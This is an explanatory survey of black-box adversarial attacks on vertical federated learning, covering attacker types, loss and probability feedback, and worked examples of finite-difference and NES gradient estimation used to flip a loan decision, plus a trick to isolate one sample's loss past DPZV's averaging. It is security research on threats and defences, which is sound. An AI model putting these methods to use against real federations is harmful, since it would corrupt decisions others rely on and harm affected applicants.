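# Black-box adversarial attacks on vertical federated learning using only loss values

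## How vertical federated learning makes a prediction, and who can attack it

Vertical federated learning (VFL) lets several organisations train and use one machine-learning model together when each holds different information about the same people or objects. The organisations, called parties or clients, keep their raw data on their own machines and exchange only intermediate numbers they compute from it. No party can make a prediction alone, so a party that sends false numbers can change a result the others rely on. An outsider who intercepts and rewrites a party's messages can do the same.

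In a black-box adversarial attack on VFL, the attacker deliberately alters the numbers without knowing the model, observes how the output changes, and alters them again. In the loss-only form, the attacker's only guide is the loss value, a single number that measures how far the output still is from the one they want.

Google proposed federated learning in 2016 for training across millions of phones, and groups of organisations soon took up the idea (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2022, *Vertical Federated Learning*). In horizontal federated learning, the original form, the parties hold the same kinds of features for different samples, and each ends up with a full copy of the shared model. Each party can then predict alone, so a dishonest participant cannot interfere with another's predictions after training. *ADI* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) gives this as the reason its attack exists only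 in vertical federated learning.

Vertical federations are small and mostly commercial. Pang and colleagues say that most real-world designs have two participants and the largest has four. Liu and colleagues mention WeBank, a Chinese bank that works with an invoice agency to build risk models for its business customers.

### A loan decision, step by step

*Hijack Vertical Federated Learning Models As One Party* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a bank that wants to predict which loan applicants it should lend to. The bank holds the applicants' savings and loan records, while a financial company holds records of the same people's shares and other securities. The bank also has the labels, which are the known outcomes of past applications from which the model learns. The bank is the active party because it has the labels and the prediction task. The financial company is a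 passive party because it contributes features but has no labels.

The two parties must first find out which customers they share. They use private set intersection, a cryptographic procedure that *On the Inference (In-)Security of Vertical Federated Learning* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes as common practice. The parties agree on an identifier, such as an account number, and a format for it, then turn each identifier into a scrambled token and match the tokens. This produces a list of shared customers, and neither party learns who the other's remaining customers are.

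The parties then train their models together. Each party has a bottom model, which turns its own features into a list of numbers called an embedding. A top model on the server turns the embeddings of all parties into a prediction. For each batch of past applicants, the bank compares the predictions with the known outcomes and computes the loss. It then sends the financial company the gradient of that loss, which gives, for each number in the company's embedding, the rate at which the loss would change if that number rose slightly and everything else stayed the same. Both parties adjust their models to lower the loss, and the cycle repeats. After training, the company receives no more gradients, because making a prediction only requires computing the embeddings and passing them through the top model.

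Now a new applicant asks for a loan. The bank sends the financial company the applicant's identifier and, under the pay-as-you-go arrangement that Huang and colleagues describe, a fee for the lookup. Each party runs its bottom model on its own record of the applicant and sends the embedding to the server. There the top model produces a probability vector, with one probability for each class: say 0.9 for "reject" and 0.1 for "approve". In the notation of Yao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Constructing Adversarial Examples for Vertical Federated Learning*, a prediction with $M$ parties is

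$$h_m = f_m(x_m), \qquad p = f_0(h_1, \ldots, h_M),$$

where $x_m$ stands for the features of party $m$, $f_m$ for its bottom model, $h_m$ for its embedding, $f_0$ for the top model and $p$ for the probability vector. The predicted label is the class with the highest probability. Embeddings can be quite short. In the experiments of Qiu and colleagues each party sent 16 numbers, so with two parties the top model worked from 32.

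A query is one submission of a sample's embeddings to the server, which returns an output. Yao and colleagues assume that the server sends $p$ back to every party and accepts up to $Q$ queries for the same sample. They justify allowing repeated queries by the need to recover from lost transmissions. Whether a real passive party would have this much access is debatable.

Systems differ in who coordinates the process and who runs the top model. In Liu and colleagues' account, the active party usually coordinates everything, whereas Qiu and colleagues place the top model with a neutral third party. In Huang and colleagues' version, a coordinator joins the embeddings and the active party runs the top model. The top model may also be a fixed formula with nothing to train, and the bottom models may be logistic regressions or decision trees, although research on attacks deals mainly with neural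 networks. In all these designs, $f_0$ needs an embedding from every party, and this is the feature that matters for an attack. The bank cannot simply drop a financial company it has come to distrust. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* that excluding a party typically means rebuilding the system from scratch.

### Adversarial examples and the loss

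An adversarial example is an input that someone has modified so that a trained model gives a wrong output. Among the well-known cases that Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, cite in their taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology are altered images that led a classifier to label stop signs as speed-limit signs. Against an ordinary image classifier the attacker can usually modify the whole input. In VFL it controls only some of the embeddings. Write $h_a$ for those and $h_b$ for the honest remainder. The attacker adds a perturbation $\eta$ to its part, and the server computes

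$$p = f_0(h_a + \eta,\; h_b).$$

The attack is harder because the applicant's savings and loan records, which are reported honestly, still push the prediction toward rejection no matter how the financial company distorts its own contribution.

A perturbation budget limits the size of $\eta$. Yao and colleagues tie it to the spread of the embedding itself:

$$\|\eta\|_\infty \le \beta\,(ub - lb).$$

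Here $ub$ and $lb$ are the largest and smallest numbers in $h_a$, $\beta$ is a constant between 0 and 1, and the left-hand side is the largest change to any single number. If the financial company's embedding has numbers from −2 to 3 and $\beta$ is 0.1, each number may move by at most 0.5. Yao and colleagues use the limit to represent what a simple anomaly detector, one that checks the size of the numbers, would let through. This reason suits embeddings better than the traditional one, which is that a person looking at the altered input should notice nothing, because nobody can judge an embedding by eye as they can a photograph. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) repeat the traditional reason in their general definition of an attack in *VTarbel*.

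In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a label $y_v$ and tries to make the model assign it to samples that it would otherwise classify differently. In an untargeted attack, the attacker picks a label $y_u$ that the model currently assigns and tries to make it assign any other label instead. The two attacks are equivalent when there are only two labels, such as "approve" and "reject", but they differ when there are more. For example, an attacker who wants a diagnostic model to miss one disease may not care which of nine other diagnoses it gives, and this is easier than forcing a chosen diagnosis.

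The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked samples on which the attacker gets what it wants. For $s$ attacked samples with predicted labels $\hat{y}_1, \ldots, \hat{y}_s$,

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{targeted}} = \frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s} \mathbb{1}(\hat{y}_i = y_v), \qquad \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{untargeted}} = \frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s} \mathbb{1}(\hat{y}_i \neq y_u),$$

where $\mathbb{1}(\cdot)$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. The choice of samples matters here. Applicants whom the bank would have approved anyway would push up the targeted rate without any attack, and Yao and colleagues accordingly aim their targeted attack only at samples whose original prediction is some other label.

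ASR is a poor guide while an attack is under way, because for a single applicant it stays at 0 until the decision flips. The loss changes sooner. Two versions are common. For a target class $t$, with $p_i$ now denoting the probability of class $i$, the cross-entropy loss is

$$\ell_{\mathrm{CE}}(p, t) = -\log p_t,$$

and the margin loss, which Qiu and colleagues use, is

$$\ell_{\mathrm{margin}}(p, t) = \max_{i \neq t} p_i - p_t.$$

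Suppose the financial company wants an approval. As its perturbation improves, the numbers might develop like this (with natural logarithms):

| Probability of "approve" | Cross-entropy | Margin | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.80 | reject |
| 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.10 | reject |
| 0.55 | 0.60 | −0.10 | approve |

Both losses decrease from the first row to the second even though the decision stays the same, and an attacker can exploit this early decrease. The margin turns negative exactly when the target class overtakes all others. For an untargeted attack, the attacker negates the loss for $y_u$, so that lowering the negated loss pushes the output away from that label.

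The bank uses the same kind of formulas in training to measure the distance from the true outcome, which only it knows. The attacker replaces the true outcome with a label of its choice, so it doesn't need access to the bank's labels, but it does need $p$ or an equivalent report of the loss.

With the gradient of this loss with respect to $h_a$, an attacker could repeatedly move every number a little in the direction that lowers the loss, while staying within the budget. A white-box attacker knows the model and can compute that gradient exactly. In VFL, this requires the top model's parameters and the honest parties' embeddings, which Qiu and colleagues note are confidential. A black-box attacker has only what the server returns to its queries, so it must approximate the gradient by comparing the loss values of slightly different embeddings. The term "black-box" is a little loose here, because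 a party to the federation knows its own features and bottom model, and the term covers only the rest of the system.

Optimisation researchers usually use "federated black-box attack" in a different sense from the one used here. In the experiments in *Communication-Efficient Stochastic Zeroth-Order Optimization for Federated Learning* (Fang, Yu and colleagues, 2022) and *Federated Zeroth-Order Optimization with Direction Aggregation and Variance Reduction* (Dang and Li, 2026), clients with separate images cooperate to find one perturbation that fools an ordinary central classifier.

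### Who attacks, and when

The attack takes place at prediction time, after the model has been trained and its parameters fixed. In a backdoor attack, by contrast, the attacker manipulates training so that the model learns to associate a hidden trigger with a chosen output, as Zhao and colleagues explain. *Is the Trigger Essential?* (2026) describes a prediction-time attacker as honest but curious during training, meaning that it follows the protocol while learning what it can, and malicious only afterwards. Huang and colleagues consider this stealthier, because a training-time attacker has to falsify its contributions over a long period and leaves statistical traces. That is plausible for checks on training, but the server can still inspect the embeddings that arrive with each new applicant.

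Researchers have considered two kinds of attacker. One is a dishonest passive party, such as the financial company in the loan example. Qiu and colleagues imagine it selling a service that changes the outcome of people's loan applications. Pang and colleagues suggest another motive. If parties earn fees according to how important their data were to each prediction, a party can profit by making its own contribution dominate. Such an attacker can change only its raw features or the embedding it sends. Changing the features is more restrictive because they must remain valid (in Tan and colleagues' example, a pixel value must lie between 0 and 255), whereas an embedding has no such natural limits. The attacker's power also depends on its feature share, the fraction of all input features that it holds. Qiu and colleagues varied this share from 10% to 90% in their experiments, assuming that a party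 with more features has more influence on the result.

The other attacker is an outsider. Yao and colleagues study a man-in-the-middle attack, in which the outsider reads messages between the parties and the server and replaces them before they arrive. Limited bandwidth and computing power allow it to take over at most $C$ of the $M$ connections at a time, but it can switch to different ones from one round to the next. The set it alters in a given round is the corruption pattern. This attack is most plausible where there are many parties and weakly protected links, and Yao and colleagues mention networks of sensors that report to a central processor. It seems less plausible between a bank and a financial company, because the outsider must be able to read and rewrite the messages, and Liu and colleagues describe systems in which the parties encrypt their embeddings before sending them. The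 outsider also starts with less knowledge than a dishonest party, because it has no features or bottom model of its own and sees only the embeddings on the connections it controls and the predictions that come back.

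## When an attacker can see a loss value

An attacker who sees "only the loss" may have one of two kinds of access. In most research on attacks, the server returns the whole probability vector, and the attacker computes a loss from it for any label it chooses. In a less common way of training VFL models, the server computes the loss from the true label and sends that number to a party. The probability vector gives an attacker much more information than the single loss value. Researchers disagree about whether a passive party in a real federation gets any such feedback, and the answer seems to depend on the federation's purpose.

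### Computing a loss from the server's answer

Yao and colleagues write that their attacker can access only the value of the loss function. But every party in their system receives the full probability vector, so "only" here means "without the gradient". The attacker computes the loss itself, as in the attack by Qiu and colleagues.

The attacker can compute the loss for every label from one server answer. If a three-class model returns the probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the cross-entropy is 0.511 for class 1, 1.204 for class 2 and 2.303 for class 3. If the attacker decides halfway through the attack that class 3 would be an easier target than class 2, it can recompute the losses from the answers it already has.

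### Loss values in place of gradients

In ordinary VFL training, the server sends each passive party a gradient. Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2022) object to this for three reasons in *Desirable Companion for Vertical Federated Learning*. First, some models have no computable gradient. Second, gradients leak information. One known attack infers the training labels from them, and another plants a backdoor by recording one sample's gradient and substituting it for another's. Third, gradients can be long, and therefore slow to send. In the paper's measurements, sending gradients took about 7% longer than sending loss values when each party held 12 features, and almost six times as long when each held 5,904.

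Their alternative, AsyREVEL, uses zeroth-order optimisation, which improves a model using a function's values without its gradient. One exchange between a passive party $m$ and the server works as follows.

1. The party picks one training sample at random and computes its embedding $h_m$ with the current weights $w_m$ of its bottom model. It then shifts the weights by a small step $\mu$ in a random direction $u$ and computes a second embedding of the same sample, $h'_m$.
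2. It sends both embeddings to the server.
3. The server combines each of them with the embeddings it last received from the other parties for that sample. It runs the top model twice and compares the results with the true label $y$, which gives two losses.
4. The server sends both losses to party $m$ and to no other party. It also computes a third loss, with the top model's own weights shifted, but keeps that one to improve the top model.
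5. The party turns the two losses into a gradient estimate and adjusts its weights.

The two losses are

$$L = \ell\big(f_0(\ldots, h_m, \ldots),\, y\big), \qquad L' = \ell\big(f_0(\ldots, h'_m, \ldots),\, y\big),$$

and, apart from a penalty on large weights that the party adds on its own side, the gradient estimate is

$$\hat{g} = \frac{d_m}{\mu}\,(L' - L)\,u,$$

where $d_m$ is the number of weights in the party's bottom model. If $\mu$ is 0.001, the value in the paper's experiments, and the loss falls from 0.5110 to 0.5108, then it is falling at a rate of 0.2 per unit of movement along $u$. The party therefore moves its weights further in that direction.

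The party receives two plain loss values for a single sample, with no averaging over a batch and no noise. Zhang, Gu and colleagues regard this as safe, and state a theorem that zeroth-order training defends against existing attacks on VFL, even by malicious parties. They prove it by going through the attacks known at the time and noting that each needs gradients or model parameters that the system no longer transmits. An attack guided by loss values needs neither, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Their experiments measure speed, communication and accuracy, but don't test any attacks.

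A dishonest party could abuse the exchange because the server cannot verify that $h_m$ and $h'_m$ came from the party's bottom model. The party could instead send two embeddings of its own design and learn which one gives the top model a lower loss on the true label.

The server can compute these losses only if it has the true label. It has one for every past applicant in the training data, but not for a new applicant, because nobody yet knows whether that person will repay. The attacking party therefore stops receiving losses when training ends, unless the parties later retrain on cases whose outcomes have become known. To attack at prediction time, it would have to learn something from old samples and apply it to new ones. Replies from late in training would be the most useful for this, because the top model changes during training and later replies come from a version closer to the final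 one.

A later zeroth-order system gives away less. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DPZV*, add differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that limits how much any one person's record can affect what a system releases. Here the party works with a batch of $B$ samples. It shifts its weights by a step $\lambda$ in a random direction and by the same step in the opposite direction, and uploads the two resulting embeddings for every sample. For each sample $i$ the server computes the losses $L_i^+$ and $L_i^-$ and divides their difference by $\lambda$. It cuts any result above a threshold $C$ down to $C$, averages over the batch and adds random noise $z$:

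$$\Delta = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \mathrm{clip}_C\!\left(\frac{L_i^+ - L_i^-}{\lambda}\right) + z.$$

The party receives only $\Delta$, a noisy average of differences between losses. This is enough for training, because the party knows the direction it chose and can move its weights along or against that direction. It never sees a loss value, so it cannot tell from this average whether the model is right or wrong about anyone.

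A party can get around the averaging to study one sample. In a batch of 100, it can upload two identical embeddings for each of the other 99 samples, so that their differences are exactly zero. If the remaining sample has a difference of 0.5, the average is 0.005, and the party can multiply it by 100 to recover the original. The noise prevents this if it is large compared with 0.005. The server could also detect the identical pairs easily, since an honest party would hardly ever send them.

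### How much each kind of feedback reveals

The table ranks the possible kinds of feedback by how directly they help an attacker improve its embedding.

| Feedback | What the attacker learns | Where it can arise |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How to change every number in its embedding to lower or raise one loss | Ordinary VFL training |
| Probability vector | The loss for every label, and the predicted label | Prediction, if the server shares its output |
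| One loss value | The probability of one label | AsyREVEL training |
| Label only | Whether the decision has changed | Prediction, if the party learns the decision |
| Nothing | Nothing | Prediction, if the party only supplies features |

A gradient comes first because it replaces many queries. Qiu and colleagues use two queries to estimate the slope for one number of the embedding, so they would need 32 queries to approximate one gradient for an embedding of 16 numbers. A probability vector is more flexible in one respect, because an attacker who has it can choose any label, whereas the gradient in ordinary training is computed from the loss for the true label.

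A single loss value reveals less than a full probability vector. Suppose class 1 is the true label and compare the outputs (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.1, 0.3). The cross-entropy depends only on the probability of class 1, so it is $-\log 0.6 = 0.511$ in both cases. An attacker that wants the model to predict class 2 should much prefer the first output, where the loss for class 2 is 1.204 instead of 2.303, but it cannot distinguish the two if it sees only the true-label loss. It can raise that loss, which lowers the probability of class 1, but it cannot control whether class 2 or class 3 gains.

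The loss value may be enough for an untargeted attack, where the attacker only wants the model to stop predicting the true label. A rising loss means that label's probability is falling, but the attacker can't always tell when the prediction has changed. A loss below $\log 2$, or 0.693, means that the true label has a probability above one half, so the model still predicts it. With $c$ classes, a loss above $\log c$ means that the true label has a probability below $1/c$, so some other class must be more probable. Losses between these values are ambiguous. For example, if class 1 is the true label, a loss of 0.916 fits both the probabilities (0.4, 0.35, 0.25), where the model still predicts class 1, and (0.4, 0.5, 0.1), where it predicts class 2. With ten classes, as in AsyREVEL's image experiments, the ambiguous range is 0.693 to 2.303.

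All this assumes that the model classified the input correctly before the attack. If it already assigned the wrong label, raising the true-label loss only lowers the probability of a class that was not the top prediction.

Two-class tasks escape the problem because the two probabilities add up to 1. Whatever one class loses, the other gains, and the attacker can convert a loss $L$ for the true label into the loss for the other label:

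$$L_{\text{other}} = -\log\left(1 - e^{-L}\right).$$

With only two labels, such as "approve" and "reject", a true-label loss of 0.511 means the true label has probability 0.6 and the other has 0.4, so the loss for the other label is 0.916. The ambiguous range also disappears, because $\log c$ equals $\log 2$. The true-label loss therefore gives the attacker as much information as the full probability vector, as long as the attacker knows which label is the true one. Otherwise the attacker knows the two probabilities but not which label has which.

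A passive party has no labels, but it may be able to learn some. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a financial institution could pose as a financial adviser and ask a customer how large their loan at the bank is.

Whether one loss value or the predicted label is more useful depends on the attacker's aim. For an untargeted attack, the loss is far more useful because it changes before the predicted label does. In a targeted attack with many classes, the attacker can see from the label when it has reached the class it wants, which it can't see from the loss on the true label. An attacker who sees no scores needs different methods.

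### Whether passive parties see the output

Qiu and colleagues give two reasons why a passive party might receive probabilities. First, in what they call consulting-like scenarios, the party needs the details of a prediction to make its own further decisions. Second, if the federation pays each party according to how much its data contributed, calculating that contribution requires the probabilities.

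The support for the first reason is weaker than it looks. One of the two works cited for it, *Feature Inference Attack on Model Predictions in Vertical Federated Learning* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2020), is about an attacker who uses predictions to reconstruct another party's features. *Comprehensive Analysis of Privacy Leakage in Vertical Federated Learning During Prediction* (Jiang, Zhou and Grossklags, 2022) identifies that attacker as the active party. It also says that during prediction all parties compute the confidence scores together and the active party receives the result. The bank almost certainly sees its own model's output, but the attack on the bank requires the financial company to see it too.

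Payment is a better reason to give parties access, but it doesn't require live access. The bank or a neutral server could calculate each party's share at the end of the month and send a statement. A party that distrusts the statement might insist on seeing the underlying probabilities, but these could still arrive too late to guide an attack on a pending application.

In Qiu and colleagues' description of VFL training, the output goes to the party that owns the labels. They also design a version of their attack for a party that is paid to provide features but gets no feedback. Yao and colleagues, by contrast, assume that outputs are shared.

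Zhao and colleagues reject this. They study backdoor attacks, and they count all three versions of Qiu and colleagues' attack as backdoor attacks, including the one that doesn't interfere with training. They argue that access to the output directly conflicts with the VFL setting, because passive parties have no access to the top model. They add that a passive party is unlikely to know the task, the number of classes or what the classes mean, since the active party doesn't have to disclose any of it. They conclude that no existing backdoor attack is feasible under realistic assumptions.

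The argument about the top model is too strong, because sharing a model's output is a separate decision from sharing the model. Users of commercial AI services see a model's output without having the model, and so does every party in Yao and colleagues' system.

The point about the task is stronger, because an attacker can't compute a targeted loss without knowing which entry of the probability vector stands for the result it wants. If the financial company receives (0.9, 0.1) with no explanation, it can still push the second number up, but it may not know whether this helps or harms the applicant. The task is easier to hide in some federations than in others. For example, a company that supplies securities records to a bank's lending department can probably guess what they are for.

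Zhao and colleagues' own proposal also weakens their position a little. In the workflow they recommend for studying realistic backdoors, the attacker learns what each class means after deployment by sending altered queries and "observing responses", so it must receive some response. That response could be only the final decision (label-only feedback), which a party might learn by having an accomplice apply for a loan or an insurance policy.

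Documentation for real systems gives some evidence about which parties see the loss, but it consists of tutorials and product descriptions, so it shows what the software does by default rather than what any particular federation has agreed. Two open-source frameworks match Zhao and colleagues' description. FATE's *Hetero-NN Tutorial* trains a model on 569 samples with two parties. One has the labels, 10 features, the top model and the loss function. The other has 20 features and a bottom model, and the code sets its loss function to "None". Over three rounds of training, the first party's log records losses of 0.7817, 0.5714 and 0.4975, while the second party's log shows a placeholder of 0.0 each time. Both parties take part in the prediction run afterwards, but only the one with the labels evaluates the results.

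Fedlearner, a framework from ByteDance, divides the work similarly. According to Intel's guide, the active, or leading, party computes the loss and passes a gradient back to the other party. In the sample run, the leading party's exported model takes the other party's embedding as an input and produces the output. The other party therefore receives gradients during training, but would see predictions only if the leading party shared them.

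Evidence for the opposite view is more ambiguous. Alibaba Cloud's *Workflow* page for its joint modelling service describes each participant as using its data and its part of the model to perform a joint prediction and "obtain the final scoring result". Read literally, this means every participant gets the score, but it could equally be a loose description of the whole process.

In a 2025 tutorial for SecretFlow, another open-source framework, the score goes to whichever party sends the request. A party called Alice submits three customer identifiers and gets back a score of 0.9553803827339434 for each. The other party, Bob, has the same type of service address, so the software seems to allow requests from either side. It is unclear from the tutorial which party holds the labels. If Bob holds them, Alice is receiving scores without having labels, and sixteen decimal places would be enough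 to show even a tiny change in an embedding. An operator could protect against this by rounding or withholding the scores.

The two views therefore suit different kinds of federation. When a bank buys features from a data supplier, as in the loan example, the supplier has no obvious reason to see the result, so Zhao and colleagues' assumption is the better default. Assuming shared outputs makes more sense when several organisations use the same prediction. Two lenders might both want a risk score for a common customer, or each device in the sensor networks that Yao and colleagues mention might have to act on the result.

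An outsider who intercepts messages also depends on whether the server sends output to passive parties. If it doesn't, the outsider can't read any output on their connections. The connection to the active party does carry the result, but an attacker who can rewrite messages there has little need for adversarial examples, since it could change the decision itself. Altering embeddings makes more sense when the server broadcasts the result to many parties and the attacker can reach only a few of them.

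### Asking more than once about the same sample

An attack that compares outputs requires the attacker to submit several versions of its embedding for the same applicant and receive an output for each. Yao and colleagues allow the attacker to resubmit because transmissions can get lost.

Lost messages are a good reason to let a party resend an embedding, but not to let it send a different one. If the first embedding never arrived, there was no earlier answer to compare with. If the answer was lost on its way back, the server can resend the stored answer without running the model again. The attack needs a server that computes a new answer for each new embedding. A simple implementation may well do this, but reliable communication does not require it.

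The attacker's opportunities also depend on who can start a query. In Zhao and colleagues' description, the active party sends out a sample's identifier and the passive parties respond. A dishonest supplier therefore has to wait for the bank to send a query, and the bank has little reason to ask twice about the same person, particularly if it pays for each lookup. SecretFlow's arrangement would suit an attacker better, since a party that can send requests can choose which customer to query and when. Even there, a long series of requests about one customer would be noticeable to anyone who checked, and Alibaba Cloud's console includes a tool for monitoring how often participants call a model.

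Qiu and colleagues accept that an attacker may be unable to query the model repeatedly about the target person, because lenders often allow only one application within a given period. Their attacker therefore experiments beforehand on other people's records, but must still be able to submit many queries about those people and see the resulting probabilities.

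## Building a perturbation from loss values

An attacker who can submit several embeddings for the same applicant and gets a probability vector back each time needs a rule for choosing the next embedding. The attacker can estimate the gradient from differences between loss values and move against it, or make random changes and keep those that lower the loss. Both approaches are still current. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) and *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) divide attacks on returned scores into these two families and present defences against them.

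### Four queries in place of a gradient

The loan example is easier to follow with very short embeddings. Suppose the financial company, which is the attacker, sends the two numbers (0.2, −0.1), and the bank's honest embedding is the single number −0.6. The top model multiplies them by the weights 1.5, −2 and 2 and adds the results. The sum is the logit $z$, the raw score from which the model computes a probability:

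$$z = 1.5(0.2) - 2(-0.1) + 2(-0.6) = -0.7.$$

A logistic function turns the logit into the probability of "approve":

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} = 0.332.$$

The model approves when $p$ is above 0.5, so it rejects this applicant. The cross-entropy loss for "approve" is $-\log p = 1.103$.

The attacker doesn't know the weights or the bank's number, but it can find out how the loss responds to each of its own two numbers by moving that number up and down by 0.01 while keeping the other fixed.

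| Embedding sent | Probability of "approve" | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| (0.21, −0.10) | 0.3351 | 1.09319 |
| (0.19, −0.10) | 0.3285 | 1.11323 |
| (0.20, −0.09) | 0.3274 | 1.11659 |
| (0.20, −0.11) | 0.3363 | 1.08987 |

The first two losses differ by −0.02004 over a distance of 0.02, so the slope for the first number is −1.002. The last two give a slope of 1.336 for the second, so the estimated gradient is (−1.002, 1.336). Someone who knew the model could calculate the gradient directly as $-(1-p)$ times the weights (1.5, −2) and would get the same result to three decimals.

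Based on the signs, the attacker raises its first number and lowers its second. If it may change each by up to 0.3, it sends (0.5, −0.4). The logit becomes 0.35, the probability rises to 0.587 and the model approves.

### How large the test step should be

For an embedding of $d$ numbers, the attacker repeats this for each number $i$:

$$\hat g_i = \frac{L(\eta + \mu e_i) - L(\eta - \mu e_i)}{2\mu}.$$

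Here $L(\eta)$ is the loss at perturbation $\eta$, $\mu$ is the test step, and $e_i$ is a vector with 1 in position $i$ and 0 elsewhere. The formula is the symmetric finite difference, which *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) used with a step of 0.0001 to attack image classifiers.

An attacker could save almost half the queries by comparing each upward step with the unchanged embedding instead of a downward step, but the slope estimates would be less accurate. In the example, the one-sided slope for the first number is off by 0.0025 and the symmetric one by about 0.000004. The symmetric slope is more accurate because curvature changes the loss by the same amount at both steps, so its effect cancels when the attacker subtracts one loss from the other.

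A smaller step is not always better. Berahas, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization*, give a bound on the error of the symmetric difference:

$$\|\hat g - \nabla L\| \le \sqrt{d}\left(\frac{K\mu^2}{6} + \frac{\varepsilon}{\mu}\right).$$

The constant $K$ limits how quickly the curvature of the loss can change, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest error in any reported loss value. The first term grows with the step $\mu$, while the second grows as $\mu$ shrinks, because dividing by a small $\mu$ magnifies errors in the loss. A server that rounds its probabilities introduces such errors. The table gives the estimated slope for the first number in the example, where the true slope is −1.002.

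| Test step | Full-precision output | Output rounded to three decimals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | −1.002 | 0 |
| 0.01 | −1.002 | −1.056 |
| 0.3 | −0.999 | −1.003 |
| 3 | −0.864 | −0.879 |

With rounding, the smallest step gives the attacker no information because both probabilities are rounded to 0.332. A step of 0.3 works well, but it is as large as the largest permitted change, so an attacker whose test queries must also look normal may not be able to use it.

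Chen and colleagues use the margin between log-probabilities as their loss. They found that they needed the logarithm because a well-trained classifier often gives one class nearly all the probability. If the logit in the example were −10, "approve" would have a probability of about 0.000045. The slope of the plain margin loss for the first number would then be only −0.00014, while the slope of the cross-entropy would be −1.5. Both slopes have the same sign, but rounding would erase the margin loss's slope long before the cross-entropy's.

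Estimating the gradient one coordinate at a time takes $2d$ queries, which quickly becomes impractical for images. Chen and colleagues give the example of a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels, which has 268,203 values and would need 536,406 queries for one full gradient estimate. They therefore update only a small batch of values at a time, 128 in their implementation. The other way to reduce the number of queries is to change all the values at once.

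### Random directions in pairs

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, use natural evolution strategies (NES). The attacker draws a random direction $\delta$, a vector with an independent draw from the standard normal distribution in each position. It then submits two queries, one with the perturbation moved by $\sigma\delta$ and one with it moved by $-\sigma\delta$, where $\sigma$ is the smoothing width. The difference between the two losses gives the slope along $\delta$. Multiplying that slope by $\delta$ gives a crude gradient estimate, and the attacker averages many of them. With $n$ queries, and so $n/2$ pairs,

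$$\hat g = \frac{2}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n/2} \frac{L(\eta+\sigma\delta_j) - L(\eta-\sigma\delta_j)}{2\sigma}\,\delta_j.$$

Suppose the first random direction in the loan example is (0.5, −1.2). With a small $\sigma$, the slope along it is −2.105, and multiplying the direction by this slope gives the estimate (−1.052, 2.526). Both signs are right, but the second entry is far too large. If the next direction is (1.1, 0.3), the slope is −0.702 and the estimate is (−0.772, −0.210), whose second entry has the wrong sign. The average of the two estimates is (−0.912, 1.158), which is not far from the true gradient (−1.002, 1.336). This closeness is partly luck, and another two directions might have given a much worse average.

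To see why the average approaches a gradient, take the average loss over a cloud of perturbations around the current one:

$$L_\sigma(\eta) = \mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[L(\eta+\sigma\delta)\big] = \int L(v)\,\pi(v \mid \eta)\,dv.$$

Here $v = \eta+\sigma\delta$, and $\pi(v\mid\eta)$ is its probability density, a normal distribution centred on $\eta$. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) describes such a smoothed function as a Gaussian-blurred version of the original.

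The attacker cannot differentiate $L$, because it doesn't know the model. But in the integral, $\eta$ appears only in $\pi$, and the attacker chose $\pi$ itself. The next step is an identity that *Natural Evolution Strategies* (2011) calls the log-likelihood trick: the gradient of a density equals the density times the gradient of its logarithm. For this normal distribution,

$$\nabla_\eta \log \pi(v\mid\eta) = \frac{v-\eta}{\sigma^2} = \frac{\delta}{\sigma},$$

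and therefore

$$\nabla L_\sigma(\eta) = \int L(v)\,\pi(v\mid\eta)\,\nabla_\eta\log\pi(v\mid\eta)\,dv = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}_\delta\big[L(\eta+\sigma\delta)\,\delta\big].$$

The right-hand side contains only loss values and random vectors that the attacker drew, so the attacker can approximate it by averaging over enough queries. This average approximates the gradient of the smoothed loss, which is close to the gradient of the real loss if the real loss is nearly linear across the sampled points.

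The last formula doesn't require pairs, but without them it is almost useless for small $\sigma$. In the loan example with $\sigma = 0.001$, one unpaired term is a random vector multiplied by 1.103/0.001, or 1,103, while the true gradient has entries of about 1. These large terms cancel only over a very long average, and after 50 queries the typical error in each entry would still be about 156. Berahas and colleagues note that the variance of this version grows without bound as $\sigma$ approaches zero. When the attacker uses $\delta$ and $-\delta$ together, the common 1.103 cancels when the losses are subtracted. The expected value stays the same because a normal distribution is equally likely to produce either vector.

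### What the width and the number of directions trade off

Choosing the smoothing width $\sigma$ involves the same tradeoff as choosing the step size in a finite difference. A small $\sigma$ keeps the smoothed loss close to the real one but makes the estimate sensitive to rounding and noise. A large $\sigma$ averages over small kinks and flat spots, which helps if the output changes in small jumps, but the estimated slope may differ from the one at the attacker's current embedding. Salimans and colleagues point out that the smoothed function has a gradient even where the original has none. An attacker could therefore use NES on a federation whose top model is not differentiable, provided $\sigma$ is large enough for the output to change.

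More directions reduce the randomness of the estimate. If the loss is straight over the cloud, each pair contributes $\delta(\delta\cdot g)$, where $g$ is the true gradient. The average over all possible directions is exactly $g$, but for a finite number of queries the typical error, relative to the length of $g$, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2(d+1)}{n}}.$$

For an embedding of 16 numbers, such as Qiu and colleagues used, estimating the gradient from random directions with 32 queries leaves an error about as large as the gradient itself. Reducing the error to 10% of the gradient's size would take 3,400 queries. The symmetric finite difference gives a nearly exact answer with 32. Berahas and colleagues conclude more generally that matching the accuracy of finite differences requires at least as many random directions as variables. They see no theoretical or practical advantage in random directions for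 the standard optimisation methods they study.

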